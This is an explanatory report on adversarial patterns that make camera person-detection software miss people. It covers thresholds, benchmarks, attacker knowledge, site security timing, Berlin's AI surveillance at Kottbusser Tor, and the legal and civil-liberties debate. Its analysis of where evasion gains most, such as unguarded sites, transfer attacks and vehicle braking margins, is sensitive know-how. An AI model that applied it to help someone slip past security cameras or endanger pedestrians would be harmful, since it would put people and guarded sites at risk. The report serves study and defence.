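# Adversarial evasion of person detection in surveillance systems, and the security risk it creates

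## How software decides whether a person is present, and why that decision is a target

Person detection software finds people in camera images. Security cameras, video doorbells and building sensors use it to decide when to send an alert, which footage to keep and which clips to return in a search. An evasion attack on such a system deliberately changes what the camera captures so that the trained model wrongly reports that nobody is there. Researchers usually do this with an adversarial pattern, a printed or woven design computed to lower the model's score for a person. They call the pattern a patch when it covers a small area.

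The general idea predates smart cameras. NIST (2025), the United States standards institute, cites 2004 work on fooling spam filters. It dates the image version of such attacks to 2013, when two groups independently found an effective way to compute misleading inputs for neural networks. Later experiments used physical objects instead of image files, including stickers on road signs and printed eyeglass frames.

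### From the camera to the alert

A camera produces a grid of pixel values many times a second. Software shrinks each image to the size the model expects and passes it through a neural network, a long chain of multiplications and additions. Training on labelled pictures has already set the constants in that chain. The network outputs a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how strongly the image matches what it learned to classify as a person. If the score is above a confidence threshold, the system registers a person and follows a rule, such as sending a notification, starting a recording, switching on a light, or passing the image to a larger model.

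Cost makes that last step common in cheap devices. Chowdhery, Warden and colleagues (2019), in *Visual Wake Words Dataset*, point out that most camera frames contain nothing of interest, so streaming them all to a server is neither economical nor useful. They propose running a small model on the device. Its result can trigger an alert, start other equipment or send the images for closer analysis.

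Two kinds of model can produce the score. A person/no-person classifier labels the whole image as containing at least one person or none, without locating anyone. A person detector draws a box around each person it finds and scores each box separately. Most detectors do the same for many other kinds of object, such as dogs, cars and suitcases.

Many surveillance systems then discard most of what the detector produced. The rule behind an intruder alert is typically that any "person" box above the threshold sets it off. If *s*₁ to *s*ₙ are the person scores of the boxes in one frame and *t* is the threshold, the system alerts when

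max(*s*₁, …, *s*ₙ) ≥ *t*

and does nothing otherwise. For the purpose of the alert, that is a two-label classifier with a more elaborate machine inside it.

According to NIST, detectors are harder to evade than image classifiers partly because a detector considers many overlapping candidate boxes of different sizes around the same body, and one surviving box is enough for an alert. Because the alert depends on the highest score in the frame, hiding one person also achieves little if a companion without an adversarial pattern is in view.

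### The two-label task and its benchmark

The standard public example of a two-label model comes from the smallest devices. Chowdhery and colleagues, then at Google, named their task Visual Wake Words after the spoken phrases that wake a voice assistant, because the device sleeps until a person appears. They built the training data from COCO, a widely used collection of everyday photographs in which annotators had already drawn boxes around objects. An image is labeled "person" if at least one person's box covers more than 0.5% of the image area. Of the 115,000 images, 47% have that label.

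The task became part of MLPerf Tiny, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons for machine learning on very small hardware. MLCommons' *Benchmark Suite Results* still lists person detection in version 1.3, with a quality target of 80% accuracy. The reference model takes a 96-by-96-pixel image, has two outputs and occupies 325 KB. It classifies about 86% of test images correctly. Its designers had uses such as smart doorbells in mind.

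The models and their input images are small because the chips have little memory. *Machine Learning for Microcontroller-Class Hardware* (Saha, Sandha and Srivastava, 2022) gives a typical microcontroller 128 KB of working memory and 1 MB of storage, against 4 GB and 64 GB for a phone. Such a chip costs roughly 5 to 10 dollars and can run for months on a coin-cell battery. Small images limit what a model can detect. In a frame of 96 by 96 pixels, a distant person who just meets the labelling rule's threshold of 0.5% of the area is a smudge of about 46 pixels, less than a seven-by-seven square.

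The 86% accuracy comes from a small reference model and does not represent the whole field. TensorFlow (2019) reported that winning entries in a challenge on the same task reached 94.5% and 95%. Those figures also call for caution, because Banbury, Njor and colleagues (2024), in *Wake Vision*, checked 500 images by hand and estimated that 7.8% of the Visual Wake Words labels are wrong. If the challenge images have the same error rate, a model that classified every image correctly would have scored about 92%, and a higher score would require matching some of the wrong labels.

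Wake Vision has almost 6 million images, compared with about 123,000 in the dataset it is meant to replace. Workers relabelled its validation and test images by hand, reducing the estimated label error in those images to 2.2%. A photograph or painting of a person no longer counts as a person, so a model trained on Wake Vision should be less likely to mistake a portrait on the wall for someone in the room. The dataset also includes separate tests for dark images, distant people and several other conditions, because a single accuracy figure doesn't show how a model performs in each.

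For security purposes the results are mixed. Training on Wake Vision raised accuracy by up to 6.6% for one model, and in dark images it improved the F1 score from 0.81 to 0.85. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls both when a model misses people and when it reports people who are not there.) On distant people it did worse, scoring 0.59 against 0.67 for the older dataset, because Wake Vision by default leaves out people who fill less than 5% of the image. That minimum is ten times the older one, and was chosen because including smaller figures hurt performance elsewhere. Such a model therefore handles someone crossing the far end of a car park badly, even without an attack. The best version of the small model that Banbury and colleagues used for their main comparison, trained on both halves of the new data, reached 85.7% accuracy on the new test images, which means it got one in seven wrong.

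### Thresholds and the two kinds of error

A missed detection occurs when the system fails to report a person who is present, and a false alarm occurs when it reports a person who is not there. Recall is the share of people present that the system detects. The threshold sets the balance between missed detections and false alarms.

Suppose one camera records 1,000 clips in a week. Twenty of them show one person each, and the other 980 show rain, headlights, a cat, or a branch in the wind. The model gives every clip a score, and the owner tries three thresholds.

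| Threshold | People detected (of 20) | Missed detections | False alarms (of 980) | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 19 | 1 | 98 | 95% | 90.1% |
| 0.5 | 17 | 3 | 29 | 85% | 96.8% |
| 0.8 | 12 | 8 | 5 | 60% | 98.7% |

Every row uses the same model with a different threshold. At 0.3, the owner receives 117 alerts, of which 19 are real, or about one in six. Few people keep reading alerts when most of them are false. At 0.8, the owner receives only 17 alerts and most are real, but the system misses eight of the twenty people.

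Accuracy is highest in the row that misses the most people, because nearly all the clips are empty and empty clips are easy to get right. Software that never reported anybody would be 98% accurate on this camera. The benchmark avoids this problem by using a nearly even mix of images with and without people, but recall still can't be worked out from its single accuracy figure. With 47 person images in every 100 and 14 errors, recall could be as low as 70% if all the errors were misses, or 100% if none were. For another task in the same suite, spotting a spoken wake word in a continuous stream, MLCommons sets separate limits of eight false positives and eight false negatives. The person task has no separate limits, so a buyer can learn little from a passing grade about how many intruders the model would miss.

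Because of this trade-off, lowering the threshold to resist an attack also produces more false alarms. Suppose a pattern lowers its wearer's score from 0.9 to 0.4. The system misses the wearer at a threshold of 0.5 but still detects them at 0.3. Moving from 0.5 to 0.3 would give this owner 69 more false alarms per thousand clips, every week, to guard against an attack that may never happen. False alarms from headlights and cats therefore make evasion easier, since they lead owners to set higher thresholds, and a pattern then doesn't have to lower the wearer's score as far.

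### Why this decision attracts attack

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, distinguish a targeted attack, which must produce one specific wrong label, from an untargeted one, which succeeds with any wrong label. Hiding from a person detector is untargeted, because the evader does not care what the system registers in place of a person. A two-label model has only one wrong label to reach. Against a detector, the attacker does not need a wrong label at all, because the detector discards any person box whose score falls below the threshold.

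How much an evader gains by not being detected as a person depends on the system's alert rule. A detector with many classes may miss the person but still report a "dog" or a "suitcase" in the same place. If the system logs every object or flags unexplained moving objects for review, the evader still leaves a trace. The evader gets the full advantage only when the rule responds to "person" and ignores every other class, a setting owners often choose to avoid alerts about animals such as cats.

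A missed detection is also harder to notice than a false alarm. A false alarm sends someone a picture, and they can see that it shows a branch and complain. A miss produces no alert, just like an empty yard, so no one has a reason to look. Over months, the owner gets a skewed view of the system's errors, because false alarms are visible and misses stay unknown unless something goes missing. Continuous recording preserves the evidence, a door contact or motion sensor can detect a person the camera missed, and storing scores below the detection threshold allows a later check. The attacker gets little feedback either, since someone approaching a camera in a shirt patterned to evade detection usually cannot see the score and learns that the pattern failed only when the alarm goes off.

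The greatest leverage comes from the position of the decision in the chain. Dela Cruz, Santos and Navarro (2026), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems*, a survey preprint, note that person detection is often the first stage of an automated surveillance system, that it may trigger recording or alerting, and that a missed detection can suppress an alarm. Banbury and colleagues describe the same arrangement from the engineer's side: an always-on "wake model" that switches on power-hungry sensors and larger, more capable models once it detects somebody. When the later stages run only on what the first one passes, the recall of the whole chain is

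recall of the first stage × recall of the later stages on the people it passed

and can never exceed the first factor. If the wake model has a recall of 85% and the large model behind it catches 99% of what it receives, the chain catches 84%. An attacker who can beat the small model has no need to beat the large one.

This argument applies best to battery cameras and cheap sensors, which save power by doing nothing until the first model triggers. It is weaker for systems that do more by default. If a server analyses every frame, the small model no longer controls what gets analysed. When a camera records continuously, a missed detection means the owner gets no immediate alert, but the footage can still be checked later. Rules that combine many frames can also compensate for detection failures that last only a second or two.

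None of this shows that an attacker would choose a computed pattern. Gilmer and colleagues argue that if an attacker has an easier way to reach the goal without causing a labelling error, studying such errors may miss what matters for that system's security. A burglar, for example, can walk around the edge of the camera's view. Web fraud provides some support for this objection. NIST describes a commercial detector of fraudulent web pages that had marked 4,600 samples as uncertain. Investigators found 100 deliberate evasions among them, which used cropping, masking and blurring rather than mathematical optimisation. Web fraud differs from burglary, but this is evidence of what real evaders do when a simple method is available.

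Gilmer and colleagues point out that camouflage, disguise, and smoke and mirrors deceive human guards too. They single out trained models because these can fail in ways that do not resemble past human or software failures, and that ordinary test images may not reveal. A design that looks to a guard like a loud jumper may remove its wearer from the detector's output. This is easier to get away with in a gated system, where no guard looks at the picture until the software has found somebody, so the pattern only has to avoid making bystanders suspicious.

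### What counts as evasion

Whether a missed detection counts as evasion depends on its cause. Gilmer and colleagues define an adversarial example as an input that an attacker has designed to make the model err, and NIST's account of attacks excludes plain inaccuracy. Missing a person because of fog is therefore an ordinary error, while missing someone because their coat has a pattern designed to prevent detection is evasion.

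Ordinary misses and misses caused by an attack look identical in a detector's output, so an experiment has to measure both. If a detector misses 15 of 100 people in plain clothes and 60 of the same 100 in patterned clothes, counting every miss gives an attack success rate of 60%. Counting only the people it detected in plain clothes gives 45 out of 85, or 53%, assuming the original 15 are still missed. Both definitions are legitimate, but a published rate means little unless the reader knows which one the study used and how often the detector missed people without an attack.

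Defeating face recognition is different from evading person detection. Face recognition takes a face that software has already found and tries to identify whose it is. A burglar in a balaclava defeats face recognition but will still set off a person alert. NIST gives the example of printed eyeglass frames that let the wearer avoid recognition or pass for someone else. It also reports more than 80,000 attempts in late 2020 to fool the identity checks of ID.me, a verification service, with masks, deepfakes and pictures of other people. Those users wanted the system to find a face and accept it.

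Covering or spraying the lens stops the camera from delivering a useful picture. In NIST's terms, this is closest to an attack on availability, while evasion violates integrity because the system keeps running and appears to work normally but returns a wrong answer. A black picture is easy to notice, and a system can raise an alert for it without having to detect people.

Attacks can also make a system detect people who are not there. Dela Cruz and colleagues list creating such ghost objects as a separate aim, which can flood a system with detections or distract its operators. Ghosts can also help real people go undetected. If the owner in the example above responds to a week of ghosts by raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.8, the system fails to report five more of the twenty real visitors, even if none of them wears anything designed to evade detection.

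### What the attacker knows

Researchers classify attacks by how much access to the model they assume the attacker has, and the same pattern can look very effective or useless depending on that assumption.

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full access to the model, including its structure and trained constants. The attacker can therefore calculate whether making each point of a pattern lighter or darker would lower the person score, and by how much, and then improve the whole pattern in small steps. Few burglars have such access to a commercial camera. NIST justifies testing under this condition on the grounds that it shows how a system holds up in the worst case, so a white-box result is best read as an upper estimate of the danger.

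A black-box attack does not require access to the model's internals. The attacker may be able to submit images and observe the model's outputs, either as scores or only as decisions. NIST reports that recent methods often need fewer than 1,000 such queries to evade a classifier, and it calls black-box attacks the most practical kind. That assessment fits an online service that accepts image files. Querying someone else's installed camera is harder because the attacker must go to the site each time, and a failed attempt may bring the police. However, an attacker who buys the same model of camera can experiment at home, so the actual difficulty lies somewhere between these two cases.

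The remaining route is transfer, in which a pattern computed for one model also works against another. The attacker obtains or trains a substitute model, carries out a white-box attack on it, and uses the resulting pattern against the real target. This can work because separately trained models often learn similar boundaries between classes. According to NIST, the target's own vulnerability and the substitute's complexity both affect whether the attack transfers.

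The training images, the benchmark and many capable detectors used for person detection are public, which helps attackers. A manufacturer who builds on one of these detectors gives the attacker partial knowledge of the finished model. Knowing a model's structure but not its final parameters is one form of what NIST calls gray-box access. The attacker also benefits from acting second. Gilmer and colleagues observe that a defender has a large advantage when the attacker must move first, because the defender can then train on examples of the attack. With an installed camera, the manufacturer has usually fixed the model before the attacker starts work.

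## Where person detection guards something, and what an evader gains

An evader who goes undetected avoids whatever the system would have done next. At a fence, that may be sending a patrol in time to stop them. On a camera that only labels clips for later searches, it may be adding a label that nobody ever searches for. The same pattern can therefore be very useful at one camera and useless at another, even if it lowers the person score equally at both.

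### What a missed detection removes

The most obvious loss is the alert. Without it nobody comes, unless another sensor or a bystander raises the alarm.

Many battery cameras save a clip only after they detect someone, so a miss also leaves no footage. Cameras that record continuously still capture the person.

An investigator still has to find the right moment in the footage. Video search tools list the times when the software detected a person, so a person it missed is not on the list. The investigator then has to watch the footage itself, and thirty cameras recording through an eight-hour night produce 240 hours of it.

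The system may also lose the person's track. Dela Cruz and colleagues describe trackers that gather evidence of identity over dozens of frames. If the detector produces no boxes for the person, the tracker has nothing to link, and the operator cannot see where the person came from or went.

Finally, some systems search for faces only inside the boxes the person detector draws, so if the detector misses a person, the recognition software never receives their face. If the software searches the whole picture, or an officer picks a still from stored footage, evading the person detector doesn't prevent face recognition, and the evader has to cover their face as well.

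### Detecting an intruder in time

Security engineers judge the protection of a site by how early it detects an intruder, how long distance, fences and doors then delay them, and how quickly guards respond. Detection can stop the intruder only if the remaining delay is longer than the response:

time to spare = delay remaining after detection − response time

Suppose guards need 300 seconds to reach a valuable asset after an alarm, and an intruder at the outer fence needs 360 seconds to reach it, including the climb, the walk and the locks. If the fence camera detects the intruder, the guards arrive with 60 seconds to spare. If the first detection comes at an inner door, 90 seconds from the asset, the guards arrive 210 seconds too late.

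With these numbers, the evader has to stay undetected for only a little over a minute past the fence, because any later detection leaves the guards too little time to respond. Even a perfect detector at the inner door would not help unless the site also added delay there. A door that held the intruder for another four minutes would give the guards 30 seconds to spare.

Other sensors can limit the damage. Suppose the fence camera is the only sensor, and it raises a timely alarm for 90% of intruders in ordinary clothes and 40% of those wearing a pattern. If the site adds a vibration sensor that detects 80% of climbers and fails independently of the camera, the chance that both miss is 2% without the pattern and 12% with it. Timely detection then falls only from 98% to 88%.

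The calculation assumes the guards must keep the intruder away from the asset, as they must to prevent sabotage. If catching a thief on the way out is good enough, a late detection is still useful. If the owner only wants evidence, the footage matters more than the alarm.

The table compares the settings where a missed person has the clearest consequences. Individual installations differ, mainly in what other sensors they have.

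| Setting | What follows when the system detects a person | What a miss removes | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fenced sites, tunnels and prisons | An alarm, with the camera picture shown to a guard | The alarm and the time to respond | Fences and doors, other sensors, patrols, continuous footage |
| Border surveillance towers | A camera follows the person and an agent receives an alert | The alert and the track | Radar, neighbouring towers, patrols |
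| Home and shop cameras | The owner receives an alert, and the camera often saves a clip | The alert, and sometimes the only footage | Locks, door contacts, neighbours |
| Police cameras in public places | The software analyses behaviour and may alert an officer | The behaviour alert | Stored footage, officers on foot, witnesses, a later face search |
| Military sentries and drones | A soldier receives a warning, and the system may follow the person or aim a weapon | The warning and the track | Soldiers on watch, radar, thermal and sound sensors |
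| Vehicles and robots | The machine brakes, steers away or stops | The avoiding action | A human driver, radar or laser sensors, contact switches |

### Places where nobody should be

An evader gains most where a person's mere presence triggers the alarm. Berlin's public transport operator, the BVG, uses cameras this way. The Berliner's *BVG Plans to Expand AI Surveillance Cameras* reports that 80 of them watch tunnels, tracks and other closed areas at 16 underground stations, mainly against vandalism, and that the BVG planned to have such systems in 23 stations by the end of the year. The alert rule can be simple because almost nobody has a reason to walk in these areas, whereas on a crowded platform an alert for every person would be useless. Someone who evades the detector in a tunnel therefore avoids the alarm altogether.

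Prisons combine such forbidden zones with controls that do not depend on software. If the system misses an inmate at the wall, staff could lose the minutes they need to stop an escape, but a head count will still show that someone has gone. Because the prison decides what inmates wear, a printed garment is a more realistic tool for somebody approaching from outside, for instance to throw a package over the wall.

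Distances are much longer along a border. A surveillance tower may use radar to find something moving and a camera to identify it as a person, a vehicle or a cow. The person label then determines whether the system alerts an agent. Someone crossing open country on foot may take hours to reach a road, so if one tower misses them, another tower or a patrol often has time to find them. The evader would have to avoid detection repeatedly, at different distances and angles.

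Berlin plans to rely more on cameras to protect threatened buildings. Officers now stand guard outside embassies, consulates and other sites. At a hearing in the city's parliament on 1 June 2026, police president Barbara Slowik Meisel said nearly 600 officers were on this duty and argued that she could not maintain the current level of security without technology (Abgeordnetenhaus von Berlin, *Wortprotokoll*, 2026). She expects the largest savings at embassies. The police are starting with buildings the city owns, so that they can later show sceptical embassies that a camera with an intervention team also protects a building.

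*Beantwortung der Berichtsbitte aus der 91. Sitzung des Hauptausschusses vom 19.11.2025* (2026), a procurement report from the interior department (Senatsverwaltung für Inneres und Sport), names the city hall, the Altes Stadthaus (an administrative building) and the Jewish Museum as pilot sites. The department planned tests from December 2026 to February 2027 and a live trial from March to November 2027. It estimated the equipment at about €1.76 million and the operating costs at about €355,000 for 2026 and 2027.

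An officer at the door can respond within seconds. An intervention team takes longer to arrive, so the cameras have to detect an intruder earlier to leave the same time to spare. An evader gains little from beating cameras that only supplement guards. Where cameras have replaced the guards, however, a missed detection may mean there is no warning at all, because no guard is there to notice the evader's odd shirt.

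heise online's *Surveillance in Berlin* reported that the police also wanted software to analyse behaviour at these buildings, with "loitering without reason" as one example. Matthias Marx of the Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, asked at the hearing how software could tell this from waiting for a bus. However well it makes that distinction, the software cannot flag someone for loitering if it never detects them.

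According to Dela Cruz and colleagues, perimeter security at night often relies on thermal cameras, either alone or with ordinary cameras. A printed design that works in daylight may have no effect on a camera that measures heat.

### Homes and shops

A home camera rarely has a guard ready to respond to its alerts. Suppose a burglar needs four minutes in the house, and the police arrive ten minutes after the owner reads the alert and calls them. Even a perfect detection at the front door would come too late for the police to stop the theft. The alert might still let the owner shout through the camera's loudspeaker or ring a neighbour, but the system would mainly provide a clip for the police. If the camera saves clips only when it detects someone, a burglar who evades detection leaves no such clip.

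During the day, a shop may use person detection to count customers or make footage easier to search, and someone the detector misses gains little while staff can see them. After closing, when nobody should be there, the shop uses the same camera to detect intruders, so someone it misses has more to gain.

The small processors in cheap cameras have other weaknesses. *TinyML Security* (Huckelberry, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses an industry scoring system to rate attacks on very small AI devices. Adversarial examples score 4.2 out of 10, a medium severity, because the attack is complex, requires physical access, and corrupts the device's output without revealing data or shutting the device down. Eavesdropping on the device's communications scores 6.5, and tampering with a model update scores 7.5.

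These figures apply only loosely to a patterned shirt. Physical access in that scoring system means handling the device, but the wearer of a shirt only has to walk into view. The score also doesn't depend on what a particular camera guards, so it would be the same for a camera that switches on a hallway light and one that watches a pharmacy.

### Soldiers, drones and vehicles

Armies use person detection in sentry cameras, to warn soldiers of people approaching a position, and in drones, to search for people from the air. An intruder who evades the camera can approach without the soldiers being warned, and a soldier who evades the drone may survive as a result. Many computed patterns are brightly coloured, though, so a soldier who wears one to evade the software becomes easier for the enemy to see. A test with US Marines showed that a sentry camera may also fail against much simpler methods.

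Person detection can also protect the people it detects. If an armed system has a rule to hold fire when people are near its target, anyone the detector misses loses that protection. The danger is easier to calculate for cars and robots.

A car travelling at 50 km/h, or about 14 metres per second, needs about 12 metres to stop under firm braking. If a person is 30 metres ahead and the detector finds them at once, the car stops with plenty of room. If detection is delayed by one second, the car still stops about 4 metres short of the person. After a delay of 1.5 seconds, only 9 metres remain when braking starts, and the car hits the person at roughly 24 km/h. Evading detection for 1.5 seconds is therefore enough to injure somebody, though it would achieve little against a burglar alarm.

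Clothing that hides its wearer from a vehicle endangers the wearer. Somebody who puts on a patterned shirt to avoid police cameras is still wearing it when they cross the road. The pattern may not transfer to a particular car's software, but the wearer has no safe way to test this. Even if it does transfer, a driver, or radar and laser sensors that react to any obstacle, may still prevent a collision. Some industrial robots stop for anything in their path without trying to classify it, so a pattern made to lower a detector's person score has no obvious way to defeat them.

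### Berlin's cameras at Kottbusser Tor

In November 2026 the Berlin police started the city's first permanent AI video surveillance of a public space, at Kottbusser Tor, as Meier (2026) reports in *Berlin startet Verhaltensscanner im öffentlichen Raum*. The busy square in Kreuzberg is one of seven places that the police classify as crime hotspots. Mannheim has had police software that analyses behaviour since 2018, and Hamburg since 2023.

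The Berlin system has 30 cameras at 15 sites. According to Meier, the software lays a stick figure over each person and converts their movements into numbers. It compares these numbers with examples from its training, and another component tries to account for context, for instance to judge whether someone has really thrown a punch. If a crime seems likely enough, or somebody is lying on the ground, an alarm sounds at the police control room.

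According to Berliner Zeitung's *KI-Kameras am Kottbusser Tor*, the monitors in a separate room of the local police station stay dark until the software sends an alert. Then a tone sounds, and the screen shows the picture from the relevant camera. One of 20 specially trained officers decides whether to send colleagues, and how many. Once the officers have assessed the scene, the screen goes dark again, as data protection rules require.

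The officers see a clear picture. Interior senator Iris Spranger, who is responsible for the police, had said in the summer that they would see only stick figures, but taz's *KI-Videoüberwachung in Kreuzberg* reports that she had to correct this when she presented the system. Berliner Morgenpost's *Wann die KI-Videoüberwachung am Kottbusser Tor in Berlin startet* adds that officers can make out faces and clothing, while the police insist that the software registers neither. Even so, a patterned shirt could still affect the software. The experiments on person detectors rely on the fact that a model with no output for clothing can still produce a different result when the clothing changes.

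Berlin's police act, which the Abgeordnetenhaus amended in December 2025, lets the software search only for behaviour that suggests a crime or an accident. It forbids automatic police action and automated biometric identification at a distance. Officers may take measures against particular people only after viewing the footage or inspecting the scene, and the software gives them no reason to look if it raises no alert.

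#### What a miss would change there

In a square full of people, this system does not raise an alert just because someone is present, so most passers-by would gain nothing by evading detection. An attacker has something to gain, but probably less than it first appears. The victim will normally be wearing ordinary clothes, and if they fall, the software may report somebody lying on the ground.

Evasion would most clearly benefit someone who wants to lie down without attracting the police. One concern of Simon Weckert, the artist behind the Digital Camouflage shirt, is that the cameras could lead the police to homeless people, as he told Koebler (2026) in *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras*. But the software may also fail to report a wearer who collapses from an overdose or a heart attack.

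All of this assumes that the software has to find a body before it can judge what the body is doing, and the stick figures suggest that it does. The supplier is publicly known to be Staige One, a company in Essen. But Weckert complained that the police would not disclose which detection model they use, so he could not say whether his shirt works on these cameras.

Footage of a person the software fails to detect is still stored. The reports put the storage period at 28 or 30 days, and the law sets a maximum of one month, with exceptions such as footage needed for a prosecution. Meier notes that if investigators need the footage as evidence, they may also have the Federal Criminal Police Office run face recognition on it. An officer can start from the stored picture, so an assailant who evaded the software on the square could still be identified if their face is visible.

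#### False alarms and unseen misses

A test in Hamburg shows why operators may want a stricter system. The software produced about 1,400 alerts, of which the police considered 11 relevant. According to taz, it also missed a brawl. Philipp Knopp, a researcher at Chemnitz University of Technology who studied the test, told the Berlin hearing that hugs, children kicking footballs and people with prams had caused alerts. He warned that the Hamburg police themselves did not consider their figures particularly valid.

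Marx illustrated the difficulty of the task with a target he had seen in the press, that three in every four alerts should be real. He assumed that 100,000 people a day pass through Alexanderplatz, another Berlin square. Because they walk past several cameras, the software would have to classify well over 100,000 scenes, with perhaps 100 to 1,000 real incidents among them. If there are 100 incidents and the software detects them all, it can raise about 33 false alerts and still meet the target, or fewer than one for every 3,000 harmless scenes. Marx argued that current research on real footage falls far short of this. With Hamburg's 11 relevant alerts, the same target would have allowed three false ones.

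The Berlin project leader, Markus van Stegen, said he was convinced his system would not produce 1,400 alerts. A better model could achieve that, but so could a higher alert threshold, which would also miss more incidents and make evasion easier. The number of alerts alone would not show which had happened.

The planned training may preserve this blind spot. Oliver Türpe, the police force's chief digital officer, told the hearing that officers would probably mark each alert as relevant or irrelevant, and that only those events would be used for further training. The police would then teach the software to avoid false alarms, but they would have no examples of the people and fights it had missed unless someone searched the stored footage for them.

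Markus Müller, who leads the Mannheim and Hamburg projects for a Fraunhofer research centre, told the hearing that software cannot prevent the first blow. He hopes to prevent what may follow by getting a patrol to the exact spot within one or two minutes. If the software misses a fight on the square, the police depend on somebody seeing it and calling them, as they did before the cameras arrived, and the victim loses the benefit of the faster response.

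### Cheaper ways past a camera

An evader has simpler options than a computed pattern. They can walk where no camera points, cover their face, or damage the equipment. Anyone estimating the risk has to compare the pattern with these alternatives.

People can easily avoid the software by going elsewhere, since it is meant to cover only one square. *Verdrängung der Schwächsten*, a news article about the people who spend time there, reports that the interior department conceded in March that people of interest to the police were moving into side streets. That was months before the cameras went up, but it suggests how people react to police pressure in general. An intruder who wants to enter a particular guarded building can't go elsewhere, and has to find a gap in that building's coverage.

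A mask does not stop the person alert, but it makes identification from the footage much harder. The Humanistische Union's *Rot-rote Polizeigesetznovelle führt zu uferloser Ausbreitung der Videoüberwachung*, an undated press release from a German civil-liberties group, goes further and claims that nobody will be able to identify masked offenders even afterwards. A thief who expects to be gone before the police arrive gains more from avoiding identification than from suppressing the alert. A careful intruder could use an adversarial pattern to gain time and a mask to protect against a later search.

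Cutting a camera's cable is easy but attracts attention. In Mannheim, Müller explained, the control room immediately receives a message if someone cuts the fibre-optic line to a camera. The police may not know who did it, but they know where to look. An adversarial pattern that evades detection triggers no such message, because the camera keeps running.

The main argument for taking adversarial patterns seriously is that automation removes the human observer who would have noticed an odd garment. At Kottbusser Tor, the monitors are dark, so officers are unlikely to see the garment unless the software has already raised an alert. The privacy rule that keeps officers from watching passers-by also makes the police more dependent on the software.

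This argument is strong for an empty site at night with one type of sensor and a slow response. It is weaker on a crowded square, where other people can see the wearer, and weaker still at a door with a guard. Even at the empty site, a computed pattern is worth the effort only if it gets the intruder past the early detection point more reliably than a blind spot or a plain disguise would.

### A security gap or protection from monitoring

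The people who run these systems regard a pattern that defeats detection as a security gap. Spranger argues that the cameras help the police recognise dangerous situations sooner and respond faster, and taz quotes her as saying they may save lives. She counted more than 900 offences at Kottbusser Tor in the past twelve months, including over 300 physical attacks. On that view, someone who evades detection may deprive a victim of help.

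Sources differ on the share of crime the cameras can address. *Verdrängung der Schwächsten* gives a much higher total for 2025 than Spranger does, about 3,400 offences, of which 461, or about one in seven, were assaults. In Spranger's figures, the share is one in three. The two totals probably count different areas or offences. Either way, the software currently doesn't look for most drug dealing and theft, so a dealer or a pickpocket gains little by evading it.

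Müller also defends the software on privacy grounds. He told the hearing that ordinary cameras record everyone, whereas AI can pick out the few relevant events. He added that Mannheim's stick figures carry no name, skin colour or religion, and cited surveys in which 84% to 85% of people in Mannheim approved of the system. Marx replied that the stick figures are not anonymous, because timestamps link them to the original video and a figure can still reveal how someone walks.

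Civil-liberties advocates see the constant analysis itself as the harm. Tom Jennissen of Digitale Gesellschaft, a German digital-rights group, says in *Verdrängung der Schwächsten* that the system analyses everyone all the time, which goes beyond creating the possibility of being watched. According to Knopp's interviews in Hamburg, the burden is also uneven, because homeless people and others who depend on a particular square cannot avoid its cameras as easily as other residents can.

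Earlier decisions by the authorities give the critics some support. rbb24's *Videoüberwachung an Kotti-Wache laut Datenschutzbeauftragter rechtswidrig* (2025) reports that Berlin's data protection commissioner, Maike Kamp, judged the existing cameras at the Kottbusser Tor police station unlawful. They covered a terrace that people had to cross to reach social counselling services, and the police had not properly considered less intrusive measures. Kamp also criticised prosecutors for using face recognition, without an adequate legal basis, on footage that included many people who were not suspects.

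The new police law adds to the concern about what happens to a picture after an alert. According to *Neues Polizeigesetz*, an article critical of the law, the police may now search the internet for faces resembling someone in a video, and contact with a suspect can be enough to justify a search. The Greens and the Left have challenged the law before Berlin's constitutional court, but Spranger expects the court to uphold it.

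Designers of evasive clothing defend it by arguing that people have no choice about being filmed. Rachele Didero, founder of the Italian brand Cap_able, points out in The Week's *Adversarial clothing could be the new trend* that people can refuse cookies online but cannot opt out of cameras in the street. Weckert wants his shirt to hide people and also to show them that they have some way to push back.

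A shirt can succeed as protest without fooling any camera, since people notice it and ask about it, but it is much less useful as protection from monitoring at a place like Kottbusser Tor. Even a shirt that defeated the behaviour analysis would leave its wearer's face in the stored video, and many of the critics worry most about that video. Calling the wearer "invisible" therefore overstates both the police's loss of security and the wearer's gain in privacy there.

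### What the law says about wearing it

Section 24e of the Berlin police act, the legal basis for the Kottbusser Tor cameras, regulates the police. It requires signs announcing the cameras and a review of their effect on crime at least every two years. It contains no rule about what passers-by may wear.

The wearer is still subject to other laws. The same act allows the police to check the identity of anyone at or right next to a designated crime hotspot, simply for being there. A conspicuous shirt could attract the attention its wearer hoped to avoid. German law also forbids people at demonstrations to disguise themselves to prevent the police from identifying them. It is doubtful whether this ban would cover a patterned shirt that leaves the face uncovered, because an officer could still identify the wearer. A court might have to decide.

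Trespass and burglary are crimes whatever the intruder wears, but a prosecutor could cite a garment designed to defeat detection as evidence of planning. Private owners can also set conditions of entry, so a shop may turn away a customer whose clothes interfere with its cameras.

Nick Tidball, a co-founder of the clothing brand Vollebak, expects lawmakers to take an interest in clothing that evades detection only if it works. The Week quotes him as predicting that truly effective clothing could "find itself banned." Such a ban would be hard to write, because a pattern may defeat one detector but not another, and the police would have to show which software it was designed to fool.

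## Attacks tested on stored images

The easiest way to test whether a pattern defeats a particular model is to use stored images. The researcher changes pixel values in an image file, runs the model again and counts the errors. These tests require few resources and are repeatable, but they involve editing the image itself, which an intruder in front of a camera normally can't do.

### Why many small changes can flip the answer

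The simplest two-label classifier is a linear model. It multiplies each input value by a constant, called a weight, and adds up the results. A positive total means "person" and a negative total means "no person". An attacker who knows the weights can lower the total by darkening every pixel with a positive weight and lightening every pixel with a negative one. If each input may change by at most *ε*, the total falls by

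*ε* × number of inputs × average weight size

A greyscale image of 96 by 96 pixels has 9,216 inputs. If the average weight size is 0.05 and the attack changes each input by 0.01, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1, the total falls by 0.01 × 9,216 × 0.05, or about 4.6. If the model converts its total into a probability with the usual logistic formula, a total of 3 means a 95% probability of a person. The attack would lower that total to −1.6 and the probability to 17%, although most viewers would not notice any difference in the picture.

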